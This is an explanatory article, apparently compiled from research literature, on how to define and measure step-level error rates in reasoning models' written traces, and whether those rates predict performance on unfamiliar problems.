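# Step-Level Error Rates of Reasoning Models and Whether They Predict Performance on Unfamiliar Problems

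## What a reasoning policy is and why its steps are measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers usually judge such a model by how often its final answer is right, because a program can check that easily. Some steps are wrong even in solutions that reach the right answer. The model's step-level error rate is the frequency of these and all other wrong steps, and it is harder to measure. Researchers want to know it partly because people read the steps and act on them, and partly because it might predict how well the model will do on problems unlike those in its training.

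### From text to policy

A language model takes text as input and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Given a word problem, a model with the right training writes its working line by line and stops after a line that states an answer. The working and the final answer together are called the trace.

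The model generates text token by token, so researchers have to decide where one step ends and the next begins. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind treated each line as a step. They used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. Other researchers divided the text into sentences or paragraphs.

With the text in steps, the model fits a frame from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. In that field a policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action. Here the situation is the problem plus the steps so far, and the action is the next step. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) writes the change from one situation to the next as

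$$s_{k+1} = [s_k, a_k]$$

where $s_k$ is the text before the step, $a_k$ is the step, and the brackets mean joining the two. A robot's motor command can turn out differently on a wet floor and a dry one. A reasoning policy's action has exactly one effect, which is that the text gets longer.

It makes sense to measure an error rate step by step because the policy starts each step from a definite text and either adds a correct step or fails to. A single error can matter a great deal, since the wrong step stays in the text from which the model computes every later one. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), an early arithmetic slip or unjustified inference typically spreads through the rest of the trace without the model correcting it.

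The policy, as the term is used here, covers only the written steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that a trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the numerical activations of the network. A step error rate therefore measures the text, which can be garbled when the internal computation is sound or tidy when the model is guessing.

### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

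Outcome supervision is training feedback that depends only on the final answer. If the correct answer is known, a program compares it with the model's answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such rewards as easy to compute and scalable but sparse, since one number for the whole trace does not show which step went wrong.

Process supervision is feedback on the individual steps, given either as worked solutions for the model to imitate or as verdicts on steps the model wrote itself. It requires much more human input than supplying only the answers. Uesato and colleagues count 1 to 4 tokens of supervision per question for an answer and hundreds for a worked solution. A year later, for the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human verdicts on single steps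 in 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style mathematics problems.

Outcome feedback is so common largely because it is cheaper than step feedback. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites the published training recipes of two prominent reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5. Both reward mainly the final answer, and neither gives feedback on separate steps, though DeepSeek's also rewards the format of the output. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* gives a theoretical defence of this practice. It proves that, under its assumptions about how well the training data cover the possible traces, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than reinforcement learning from steps. But the theorem concerns how hard it is to learn to earn reward, and a policy can earn full reward from an answer check while writing false steps.

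Neither kind of feedback has to come straight from a person or an answer key. Developers often train a second language model, a reward model, to predict it:

- An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the correct final answer. In the DeepMind study every step of a training solution carries the same label, "correct" if the final answer matched and "incorrect" if it did not, so the score after each step estimates the chance of getting there from here.
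- A process reward model learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct. Its labels can change partway through a solution: Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, then labelled every step before it "correct" and everything from that point on "incorrect". To get one score for a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the separate steps.

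Researchers can use these scores for reranking, in which the policy writes many solutions to the same problem (96 in the DeepMind study) and a selection rule picks one. The simplest rule is a majority vote over the final answers. A weighted vote adds up the reward model's scores for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose five samples give the answers 12, 12, 12, 14 and 14, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 14, by 1.7 to 0.6. Reranking doesn't change the policy, so an error rate measured on reranked solutions reflects both the policy and the selection rule.

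Reinforcement learning changes the policy. In the version that Uesato and colleagues used, called expert iteration, the policy writes many attempts, a filter keeps the good ones, and the policy then trains on those as example solutions. The filter can keep traces with the right final answer, or the trace that an outcome reward model scores highest. With a process reward model, the search can also go one step at a time. The policy proposes 96 candidates for the next step and continues from the one that scores highest.

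### The face-mask problem

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a flawed solution that an answer filter accepts. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask two times each time he goes out.

The model's trace begins correctly, multiplying three outings by two changes to get 6 masks a day. The model then writes that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", so it multiplies 6 by 2 and answers 12. The answer is correct, but both quoted statements are nonsense. The 6 is the number of masks he uses in a day, and the 2 is the number of days in the question.

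The policy that wrote this trace had learned only from final answers. A filter that checks only answers keeps the trace, and the policy then trains on all of it, including the bad sentence. Outcome labels would be "correct" for every step, while process labels would switch to "incorrect" at the second sentence.

The researchers call the example "lemon-picked", meaning they chose it because it was bad, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often. Another trace in the same paper is harder to dismiss as clumsy English around correct arithmetic. The problem states that a classroom has 30 boys, but the model repeatedly writes that there are 3. It then drops the false figure and adds 90 girls, 30 boys and 3 other children to get the correct total of 123.

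### What an answer check misses

Counting such steps matters in practice because people use the reasoning as well as the answer. A pupil who asks why Tyrion needs 12 masks gets no help from the explanation above. Uesato and colleagues point out, with education in mind, that wrong answers are comparatively easy to catch because a program can discard every trace that ends in one. That filter doesn't remove traces that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. In their own comparison, policies with similar final-answer accuracy differed considerably in how many of their right answers contained a wrong step.

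Checking only the final answer also causes a problem in training. Lightman and colleagues note that automatic grading labels solutions as correct even when they reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, so an outcome reward model learns partly from mislabelled examples.

Step errors matter more when people use traces to investigate a model. Puduppully and colleagues list debugging, auditing AI agents and searching for undesirable strategies among the current uses of traces. All of these require the trace to be reliably related to what the model did. Correct steps do not guarantee that, for the reason given earlier about internal computation, but a trace that does not validly derive its own answer is a poor basis for an investigation.

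### Right for the wrong reasons

A more ambitious case for counting wrong steps rests on the conjecture that a policy that gets the right answers for bad reasons might stop getting them when the problems change.

The worry that a model can reach right answers for the wrong reasons is older than reasoning models. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge. A model can get this right by understanding the sentence, or by assuming that a sentence implies anything one can build from its words. This shortcut usually works on ordinary data. In the standard training set, they counted 2,158 cases that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. They then wrote test sentences for which the shortcut fails, such as "The actor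 was paid by the judge", which does not imply that the actor paid the judge. Four models with high scores on the usual test mostly got under 10% of such cases right, where guessing would give 50%.

A policy could solve the face mask problem with a similar shortcut. Suppose it had learned to multiply whatever numbers a problem contains. It would compute two times three times two and get 12, which is correct. If Tyrion stayed at home on the second day, the correct answer would drop to 6, but the rule would still give 12. Nothing in the trace proves that the DeepMind model followed such a rule. The 2019 models produced only a verdict, so the researchers had to infer the shortcut from the failures it caused. A reasoning policy writes its steps down, so a bad reason might be visible there before the policy is tested on changed problems.

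The hypothesis is that if two policies answer familiar problems equally well, the one with fewer wrong steps will do better on unfamiliar problems.

A distribution shift is a difference between the problems a model trained on and those it is tested on. Problems of the same kind as the training set are in distribution, and unfamiliar problems, meaning those of a different kind, are out of distribution. For example, Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on artificial word problems that take at most 15 operations to solve, then tested them on problems that take up to 23. An operation is roughly one sum, product or copied value. A 15-operation problem is in distribution even if that particular problem was not in the training set, while a 23-operation problem is out of distribution even though each of its operations is of a familiar kind.

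Shifts can involve more than length. Uesato and colleagues also tried their GSM8K policies on pre-algebra problems from another dataset. One of these problems requires listing the factors of 20 and then the factors of those factors. In such problems, the individual steps may be new as well.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a model that has learned single steps and must chain them to solve a task it has never seen as a whole. They prove that its expected loss on the final answer is at most the sum of its expected losses on the separate steps, times a factor that depends on the length of a step but not on the number of steps. Low step error therefore limits final error if the steps are familiar and only their combination is new, though the limit loosens as the chain grows. If the steps have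 also changed, the bound gains an extra term for each step, measuring how much performance on the old steps can differ from performance on the new ones. A low error rate on familiar problems does not reduce that term. The proof also assumes that every situation has a single correct next step, which is rarely true of a word problem.

A different formal treatment, *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), splits each problem into its real logical structure and a set of shortcut features. It assumes that in training, the structure adds almost nothing to the prediction of reward once the shortcuts are known, and that the shortcuts lose their predictive power out of distribution. This describes the worry precisely, but because these are assumptions, it is not evidence that reasoning policies behave this way.

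There are reasons to doubt the hypothesis. A wrong step may be a writing mistake unrelated to how the network found the answer, and a correct step may show only that the policy has learned the style of the worked solutions it trained on. Uesato and colleagues add that wrong steps in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers, so training on answers pushes a policy towards correct steps more than it would in other domains. The step error rate might then give a researcher little information beyond what the answers provide.

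How can researchers reliably measure the rate of wrong steps in a policy's traces? And does that rate, measured on familiar problems, predict success on unfamiliar ones better than final-answer accuracy does?

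## What counts as a step, an error and a rate

The error rate of the face-mask trace depends on what counts as a step. If each sentence is a step, one of three is wrong (two sentences give the working and one states the answer), so the rate is 33%. If each clause is a step, two of seven are wrong (the one in which Tyrion goes out six masks a day and the one that fits two days into a single day), so the rate is 29%. If only the arithmetic counts, there are two steps, 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, and both are right, so the rate is zero.

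Anyone who reports a step-level error rate has decided where steps end, what makes a step wrong, and what to divide the number of errors by.

### Where one step ends

Researchers don't agree on what a step is. *TRACES* (2026) found in the literature four main ways of dividing a trace into steps: cutting by token or sentence, cutting by paragraph, having the policy write special markers between its thoughts, and asking a model to split the text.

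According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of studies split solutions into steps at every double line break. This is easy, but it makes the step count depend on how a model formats its output. A model that separates its thoughts with single line breaks will seem to take a few very long steps. Uesato and colleagues had the opposite problem because they treated every line as a step. One of their annotators marked a solution as wrong because a blank line before the final answer counted as a step, though the researchers thought the solution was correct. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a valid but unfinished step gets a bad score because the split falls at an awkward place in a sentence.

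When a model divides a trace into steps, the number of steps depends on the model's instructions. *AbductionBench* (2026) prompts the model to keep any numbering already in the trace and otherwise to treat each inferential move as one step. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) asks for every repetition, check and hesitation as a separate step. *StepWiser* (2025) instead trains a model to divide its own reasoning into complete logical leaps, which greatly reduces the number of steps per trace. A policy that rechecks a correct sum five times gains five correct steps under the *SCOPE-RL* rule and perhaps none under the *StepWiser* rule. Under the *SCOPE-RL* rule, a policy can therefore lower its share of wrong steps just by repeating itself.

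*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) divided 100 traces from reasoning models into paragraphs and then into sentences, which raised the average number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3. The study labelled each unit by its kind of thinking, not its correctness, so it gives no error rates. But if the average trace had ten wrong paragraphs with one wrong sentence in each, the switch to sentences alone would lower the share of wrong units from 9.0% to 5.5%. If most of the sentences in those paragraphs were wrong, the share might not fall at all.

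On a task with a known algorithm, researchers can make each step one operation of that algorithm. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, did this for long multiplication, a logic puzzle and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each calculation as a graph in which every node holds one intermediate value, such as the product of two digits, and links run from each operation's inputs to its output. This makes the count exact but ties it to one method. They count a value in the trace as incorrect if it is not in the reference graph, even if it belongs to another sound way of multiplying. Most reasoning problems can be solved in many ways, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out, so this approach suits few of them.

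### What makes a step wrong

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, use an algebra problem in which three kinds of error follow one another. The problem gives the equation

$$\frac{x}{3x-7}=\frac{2}{5}$$

The model copies the right-hand side as 3/5, which is a false statement about the problem. It then multiplies out and gets 5x = 9x − 20, which is an invalid inference because even the miscopied equation gives 5x = 9x − 21. Finally, it correctly solves 5x = 9x − 20 and gets x = 5, but the true answer is 14. This last step is a propagated error, meaning one that follows correctly from an earlier wrong step and is false for that reason.

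A step can be true without being supported by the steps before it. You et al. distinguish a claim that is provably false from one that merely doesn't follow from the premises. If the premises describe Sarah putting on running shoes, "Sarah lives in Philadelphia" may well be true, but nothing in them supports it. In mathematics, such a step is usually an unjustified jump, a correct result introduced with "clearly" and given no derivation. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts these jumps as errors because it calls a step wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. How large a jump is acceptable depends on the reader, so graders applying this rule still have to use judgement.

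*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, sorts existing evaluation criteria into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. One step can fail several of these, so the total number of errors across types can exceed the number of wrong steps.

Deliberately false assumptions cause the opposite difficulty. A proof that the square root of 2 is irrational usually begins by supposing that it equals a fraction, which is a correct step even though the statement is false. A grader who checks every sentence for truth would mark it wrong, along with much of what follows. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) seems to avoid this problem by defining an error as a step that commits to a false claim, since supposing something is not committing to it. The automatic method of You and colleagues, however, rejects any claim that does not follow from the claims it has kept, so it would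 probably reject the supposition too, unless someone had listed it among the premises.

Uesato and colleagues had annotators look for a "major mistake", meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second condition covers steps that are true but take the solution in the wrong direction. In the face-mask problem, a policy might add three outings to two changes of mask and get 5. The sum is correct, but the policy would have to undo this step to reach the answer of 12 masks. Despite the word "major", any incorrect information counts, even a small slip. Clumsy or pointless steps do not count if they are harmless.

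Another of their problems shows why checking the arithmetic isn't enough. Sam, a bread seller, wants to sell 120 crates but sells 65, so he misses his target by 55. The model wrote 120 − 55 = 65, and then 120 − 65 = 55. Both equations are true, but the first uses 55, the answer to the problem, before the model has derived it. The annotator marked the first equation as wrong.

Dziri and colleagues built their error types around this gap between a right number and a right derivation. They check each value in a trace against the reference graph, and separately check whether it follows from the values that the trace itself used. The multiplication 7 × 49, in simplified form, has the steps 7 × 9 = 63, 7 × 40 = 280 and 280 + 63 = 343. A step is fully correct if its value and its computation are right and the same is true of every step it depends on. Otherwise it can be one of the following:

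- A local error has correct inputs and a wrong computation, such as 7 × 9 = 62.
- A propagation error has a correct computation and a wrong input, such as 280 + 62 = 342.
- A restoration error has a correct value and a wrong computation, such as 280 + 62 = 343.

Dziri and colleagues read restoration errors as a sign of memorisation, because the model produced the right value without having computed it. Their definitions don't cover a step that has a wrong input and is also miscalculated, such as 280 + 62 = 352.

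### Steps after the first error

A trace may continue for many steps after its first mistake, and researchers label those later steps in incompatible ways. For example, a ten-step trace might contain a miscalculation at step 4. Steps 5 to 7 use the wrong result but are otherwise correct, step 8 corrects the miscalculation, and steps 9 and 10 finish the problem without further errors.

If every step from the first error onward counts as incorrect, steps 4 to 10 are all incorrect, which is 70% of the trace. Uesato and colleagues labelled their training data this way. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* does the same, on the grounds that the correctness of any single later step is ill-defined once a trace contains an error. It therefore labels the whole text up to each step rather than the step by itself.

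*Beyond the First Error* (2025) uses rules designed for self-correcting models. Under these rules, a step that builds on an error is wrong, but a step that corrects the error or starts a new, sound approach is right. Steps 4 to 7 of the ten are therefore wrong, an error rate of 40%. Someone who counted only local errors would mark only step 4 wrong and report 10%.

Whether to count mistakes that a model later repairs mattered less when traces were a few lines long and models rarely went back. Current reasoning models try approaches and abandon them, and *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds that over 80% of the step errors in traces from two such models lead to no conclusion. Whether a repaired mistake should count depends on the purpose. A teacher might excuse it, because a pupil who reads to the end of the trace gets the right explanation. Someone studying how often the model makes mistakes should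 count it. The labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats a later correction as evidence that the earlier step was wrong.

All three ways of labelling place the first error at step 4, which is a good reason to measure first errors, but "first" still needs a definition. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* records the earliest false step, whether or not it affected the answer, while *ARCHER* (2026) looks for the earliest causally relevant error. If a trace misstates a date at step 2 with no effect on the answer, then makes an error at step 7 that leads to a wrong answer, the first error is at step 2 by the first definition and at step 7 by the second.

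### Three rates

With every step labelled right or wrong, a researcher can compute several rates. Suppose a policy has written one trace for each problem. The trace error rate is

$$\text{trace error rate}=\frac{\text{traces with a correct answer and at least one wrong step}}{\text{traces with a correct answer}}$$

The trace error rate is the share of traces with a correct answer that contain an error. It is useful to someone who can already discard wrong answers and wants to know how far to trust the working behind the right ones. In the data for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 130 traces have a correct answer and no error, 24 have a correct answer and an error, and 83 have a wrong answer. The trace error rate is therefore 24 out of 154, or 15.6%.

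The name can mislead, because Uesato and colleagues describe the rate in two ways. In their introduction it measures how often the model makes any mistake in its trace. In their methods section it covers only problems with a correct final answer, and that is the quantity they report. The gap between the two is wide. If each of the 83 traces with a wrong answer contains a mistake somewhere, then 107 of the 237 traces do, or 45%. Where the final answer counts as a step, as it does for Uesato and colleagues, one can convert between them:

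$$\text{share of traces with any mistake}=f+(1-f)\,e$$

Here $f$ is the final-answer error rate and $e$ is the trace error rate in the narrower sense. A trace is valid if all its steps are correct and invalid otherwise.

The step error fraction ignores the division into traces:

$$\text{step error fraction}=\frac{\text{wrong steps}}{\text{all steps}}$$

The step-level error rate is the chance that a step picked at random from everything the policy wrote is wrong. It is useful to someone who reads isolated passages or wants to know how many bad labels a training set contains. It depends on all the choices above, including the cutting rule and the treatment of steps after an error. If each whole trace counts as one step, the rate equals the share of traces with any mistake.

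The first-error rate is the probability that a step is wrong given that every earlier step was right:

$$\text{first-error rate}=\frac{\text{traces with at least one wrong step}}{\text{steps that the policy began with no earlier error}}$$

The denominator of the first-error rate includes every step of an error-free trace and, for a flawed trace, the steps up to and including the first wrong one. This rate is the closest of the three to the probability that a policy makes an error when all its earlier steps are correct. It doesn't depend on the labels of later steps, but it does depend on how researchers divide traces into steps. If they split every step in two and the risk of an error divides evenly between the halves, a first-error rate of 2.7% falls by about half, while the chance of completing the whole trace without an error stays the same.

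A single first-error rate also averages over positions, but the rate can be computed separately for step 1, step 2 and so on, as statisticians do for the risk of death at each age. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) examined mathematics traces from 14 models by step and found that first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. The paper takes this as evidence that early divergences are the main cause of failure. But the finding doesn't show that early steps are riskier. Fewer traces reach step 15 without an error than reach step 4, and some end before then, so step 15 can have fewer first errors even if the risk per step is constant.

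Other researchers report how much of a failed trace comes before its first error. *ARCHER* divides the position of the first error by the number of steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a training reward based on the share of steps before the first error. Neither number measures how often traces fail.

### Two policies that change places

These rates can rank two policies differently. Suppose policies A and B each generate one ten-step trace per problem for 100 problems, and each solves 80 of them.

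- **Policy A:** 4 of the correct traces have one wrong step, at step 5. The 20 traces with wrong answers go wrong at step 6 and stay wrong to the end.
- **Policy B:** 12 of the correct traces have one wrong step, at step 5. The 20 traces with wrong answers are right until step 10, which is wrong.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer error rate | 20/100 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |
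| Trace error rate | 4/80 = 5% | 12/80 = 15% |
| First-error rate | 24/900 = 2.7% | 32/940 = 3.4% |
| Step error fraction | 104/1,000 = 10.4% | 32/1,000 = 3.2% |

The 900 steps in A's first-error rate come from 76 error-free traces with ten steps each, 4 traces counted through step 5, and 20 counted through step 6. For B, the total is 680 + 60 + 200 = 940.

A has a lower trace error rate and first-error rate than B, but its step error fraction is more than three times as high. Nearly all of A's wrong steps are in its 20 failed traces, which have five each. Suppose that steps 7 to 10 of those traces follow correctly from the mistake at step 6. If a researcher counts only local errors in the same traces, A has 24 wrong steps and B still has 32, so the fractions become 2.4% and 3.2% and A is ahead again.

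Nor are all the gaps equally solid. With 24 first errors against 32, the difference between 2.7% and 3.4% could easily be chance.

A school that can check answers before showing pupils the working should prefer A. B is better for someone who has to repair failed traces by hand, because they can keep nine out of ten steps in each of B's failed traces. The hypothesis that step errors predict success on unfamiliar problems is incomplete unless it specifies which of these rates is the predictor.

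### What the condition on a correct answer does

The trace error rate leaves out every trace with a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues defined it this way to isolate the errors that an answer check misses, but this makes it an odd measure of how well a policy reasons.

Suppose policy A learns to correct some of its own mistakes and now reaches the right answer in 10 of the 20 traces that used to fail. It solves 90 problems instead of 80. Each of those 10 traces still contains a wrong step, so if repaired mistakes count, the improvement raises the trace error rate from 5% (4 out of 80) to 15.6% (14 out of 90).

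The condition also means researchers test each policy on a different set of problems. Suppose policy C solves only the 50 easiest of 100 problems, all without a wrong step. Policy D also solves those 50 without a wrong step, and it solves 30 harder ones, 6 of them with a wrong step. C's trace error rate is 0% and D's is 7.5%, although D did at least as well on every problem. A researcher can remove this effect by comparing the two only on problems both solved, but that excludes the harder ones.

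There is evidence that problem difficulty matters in practice. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, studied multiple-choice questions, where a model can always guess, and found that right answers were more likely to come with wrong reasoning when the question was effectively beyond the model. In an extreme case, Dziri and colleagues tested models on products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, and found that 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the working. Their fine-tuned model failed almost completely on unfamiliar sizes, so that figure may well describe a small and unusual set of traces.

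When problems become unfamiliar, policies solve fewer of them, so the correct solutions counted in the trace error rate are no longer comparable with those on familiar problems. A rise in the rate could mean that the policy reasons worse, or that lucky guesses make up more of its successes. The rate could even fall if the policy now solves only the easiest problems.

### Scores that combine the answer and the steps

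Several current scores require both a correct answer and sound reasoning. Schumann and Riezler report process accuracy, the share of correct-answer traces whose reasoning a judge accepts. This is 100% minus the trace error rate (95% for policy A and 85% for policy B), except that their judge gives one verdict on the reasoning as a whole. They call a trace with a correct answer but wrong reasoning a false positive.

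Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, start from Pass@K, a common score for policies that get several tries at each problem. It is the probability that at least one of K traces has the right answer. They object that with enough tries a policy can hit the right answer through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K traces has both a right answer and correct reasoning. (CoT is short for "chain of thought", another name for the working.) If the policy writes $G$ traces for a problem, of which $C$ have the right answer and $D$ have both the right answer and correct reasoning, then

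$$\text{Pass@}K=1-\frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}},\qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

The fraction in each formula is the chance that K traces drawn at random from the $G$ are all failures. If four of ten traces have the right answer and only one of those four also has correct reasoning, then for K = 2, Pass@K is 1 − 15/45, or 67%, and CoT-Pass@K is 1 − 36/45, or 20%.

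CoT-Pass@K is useful for finding out whether a policy can solve a problem within K attempts with a correct answer and no wrong steps. With K = 1, it is the share of traces that meet both conditions, which is 76% for policy A and 68% for policy B. It can't separate accuracy from soundness, so a policy that solved only 76 of the 100 problems, all without a wrong step, would score the same as A. When K is large, a policy gets full credit for a problem even if only one of its many traces is good, and it can also get full credit if the judge wrongly accepts a single bad trace.

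Wen and colleagues ask a second language model several times whether the reasoning as a whole is accurate and complete, instead of dividing the trace into steps. They report results under three rules, which require at least one, a majority or all of the verdicts to be favourable. Requiring completeness excludes a policy that writes a right answer with no working, which would have a trace error rate of zero because it has made no wrong steps. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that the correctness of single steps becomes a poor guide to the correctness of the whole solution as traces grow longer.

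To isolate soundness, Wen and colleagues also compute $D/C$ for each problem, the share of its right answers that have correct reasoning, and average it over problems. Schumann and Riezler's formula instead pools the right-answer traces from all problems, which can give a very different result. Suppose a policy writes ten traces for an easy problem, all of them right and sound, and ten for a hard one, only one of which reaches the right answer, by bad reasoning. The pooled figure is 10 out of 11, or 91%, while the average over the two problems is 50%.

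The Reasoning Integrity Score in Advani (2026), *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, is the average score of the steps in a trace. Language models score each step as 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed or 0 for wrong, and Advani calls a trace flawed if its average is below 0.8. One of the paper's illustrations asks for 15% of 80. The model's first step is to multiply 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, and its second step gives the product as 12 instead of 16. Both steps would score 0, but the answer is right because the mistakes cancel. In tests of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, between 50% and 69% of right answers came from flawed traces.

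That share measures how often the working behind a right answer is bad overall, not how often it contains an error. A ten-step trace with one wholly wrong step averages 0.9 and passes, and one with two averages exactly 0.8 and also passes. A four-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.75 and fails. By this test, none of the right answers from policies A and B are flawed, although 4 of A's and 12 of B's contain a false step. Advani tried cut-offs between 0.7 and 0.9 and chose 0.8 as a compromise between missing flawed traces and raising false alarms, but acknowledges that an average can miss failures of the trace as a whole.

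With half marks, by contrast, a trace can fail even though no step is entirely wrong, because a trace whose steps are all partly flawed averages 0.5. *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026) instead counts partly correct steps as incorrect. By that rule, a ten-step trace with four partly flawed steps and six correct ones is 40% wrong, but its Reasoning Integrity Score, which gives half marks, is 0.8, enough to pass.

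The averaging also affects how to read Advani's results. Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest share of flawed traces, and Advani suggests that its longer reasoning gave it more chances to make mistakes. Longer reasoning would raise a trace error rate, which counts a trace as flawed if it contains any mistake, but extra steps do not by themselves lower an average.

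## Who or what labels the steps, and how reliably

The rates in the previous section all assume correct labels, but the people, language models and programs that supply the labels all sometimes make mistakes. A labeller's sensitivity is the share of flawed traces that it flags, and its specificity is the share of error-free traces that it passes.

When errors are rare, specificity matters more. If 3 in every 100 traces contain a wrong step, a labeller that wrongly flags 5% of the other 97 raises about five false alarms, more than the three traces with real errors.

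### Human raters

Uesato and colleagues gave each annotator the problem, the reference solution from GSM8K and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. Before this, they tested candidates on four solutions for which three of the researchers agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three of the four right to join the pool, and 21 of 91 joined.

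The researchers had annotators label a fifth of the training problems twice, and threw out the work of anyone who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. This removed 4 of the 21 annotators and about a fifth of the labels. The remaining data covered 1,560 solutions and 9,856 steps.

On the problems labelled twice, the remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .915. The researchers note that this is slightly too high because they used the same problems to decide whose work to drop.

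Raters have a harder task when measuring the trace error rate. For each of ten policies, they judged whether every step was correct in 200 traces that had reached the right answer. Each trace received two ratings, which agreed 87% of the time, with a kappa of only .34. Uesato and colleagues explain that errors can be subtler in a solution with the right answer than in one with a wrong answer, which often contains a fairly clear mistake.

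Chance agreement is also much lower for locating the first wrong step than for judging whole traces. Two people who pick a step at random will rarely pick the same one, so 92% agreement on the first wrong step is far above chance. But when most traces are correct, two people who label nearly all of them "correct" will usually agree, even if they haven't read them. Based on the published figures, chance agreement on whole traces is about 80%, so 87% is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

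Disagreement between raters can greatly change a measured error rate. One policy, trained on worked solutions and reranked by a process reward model, had an average trace error rate of 3.5% across raters, and the paper gives a range of 0.5% to 6.5%. The lower figure includes only traces that both raters flagged as flawed, and the higher figure includes traces that either rater flagged. In 200 traces, both raters flagged 1, and only one rater flagged another 12. For another policy, with a rate of 3.4%, the range starts at 0.0%, so the two raters never flagged the same trace.

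Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Even if the raters made no mistakes, 7 flawed traces out of 200 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 7.0%. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish a policy with a 3.5% trace error rate from one with a 15% rate, but not from one with a 5% rate.

Uesato and colleagues also print five randomly chosen traces that annotators had marked as flawed, and they disagree with the annotator about one, the solution with the blank line. In another, the annotator rejected a step that says 60 cookies at $0.10 each cost $6. The only visible oddity is the calculator note beside it, which shows the price as 0.1000000000000002. The researchers do not dispute that label, but a different rater could easily have accepted the step.

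The reference solution may have influenced the annotators as well. At first, the researchers also asked them to write a corrected version of each wrong step. The researchers stopped partly because the corrections tended to stay close to the reference solution, even when the model was following a different, valid method.

People find it hard to agree on where an error is in harder material. In a pilot study for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, six annotators labelled 18 solutions to advanced physics problems. The paper reports that pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. The main study compared the physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. When both labels identified a wrong step, it was the same step 51% of the time.

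Disagreement about where the first error occurs has little effect on a first-error rate, because moving the error by one step only changes the denominator by one, but disagreement about whether a trace contains an error matters much more. The 15.6% trace error rate computed from this paper's data in the previous section is based on 24 flawed traces, and an author had to settle the label for 16 of them.

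### Language models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so most recent studies use a language model to label the steps. This judge model gets the problem, the trace, and sometimes the correct answer. It returns a verdict, often with the number of the first wrong step.

ProcessBench, released in December 2024, is a widely used test of such judges. It contains language models' solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. For each solution, the judge must identify the earliest wrong step or mark the solution as error-free. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a judge that marks every solution as error-free scores zero.

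*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares several judges on this benchmark. GPT-4o averages 61.9 over the four datasets, and the best model, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, averages 73.5. None of the general-purpose judges is a reasoning model, so current systems may score higher.

ProcessBench ranks judges, not the policies that wrote the solutions. AgentProcessBench likewise scores judges of the steps that AI agents take. A correlation between two scores on such a benchmark concerns how good the judges are, and isn't evidence that policies with fewer wrong steps perform better on any task.

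*The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested eight models as judges of its 237 physics traces, with and without showing them the correct answer. The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.5. The average judge scored 0.637 without the answer and 0.796 when the prompt presented the answer as known to be correct.

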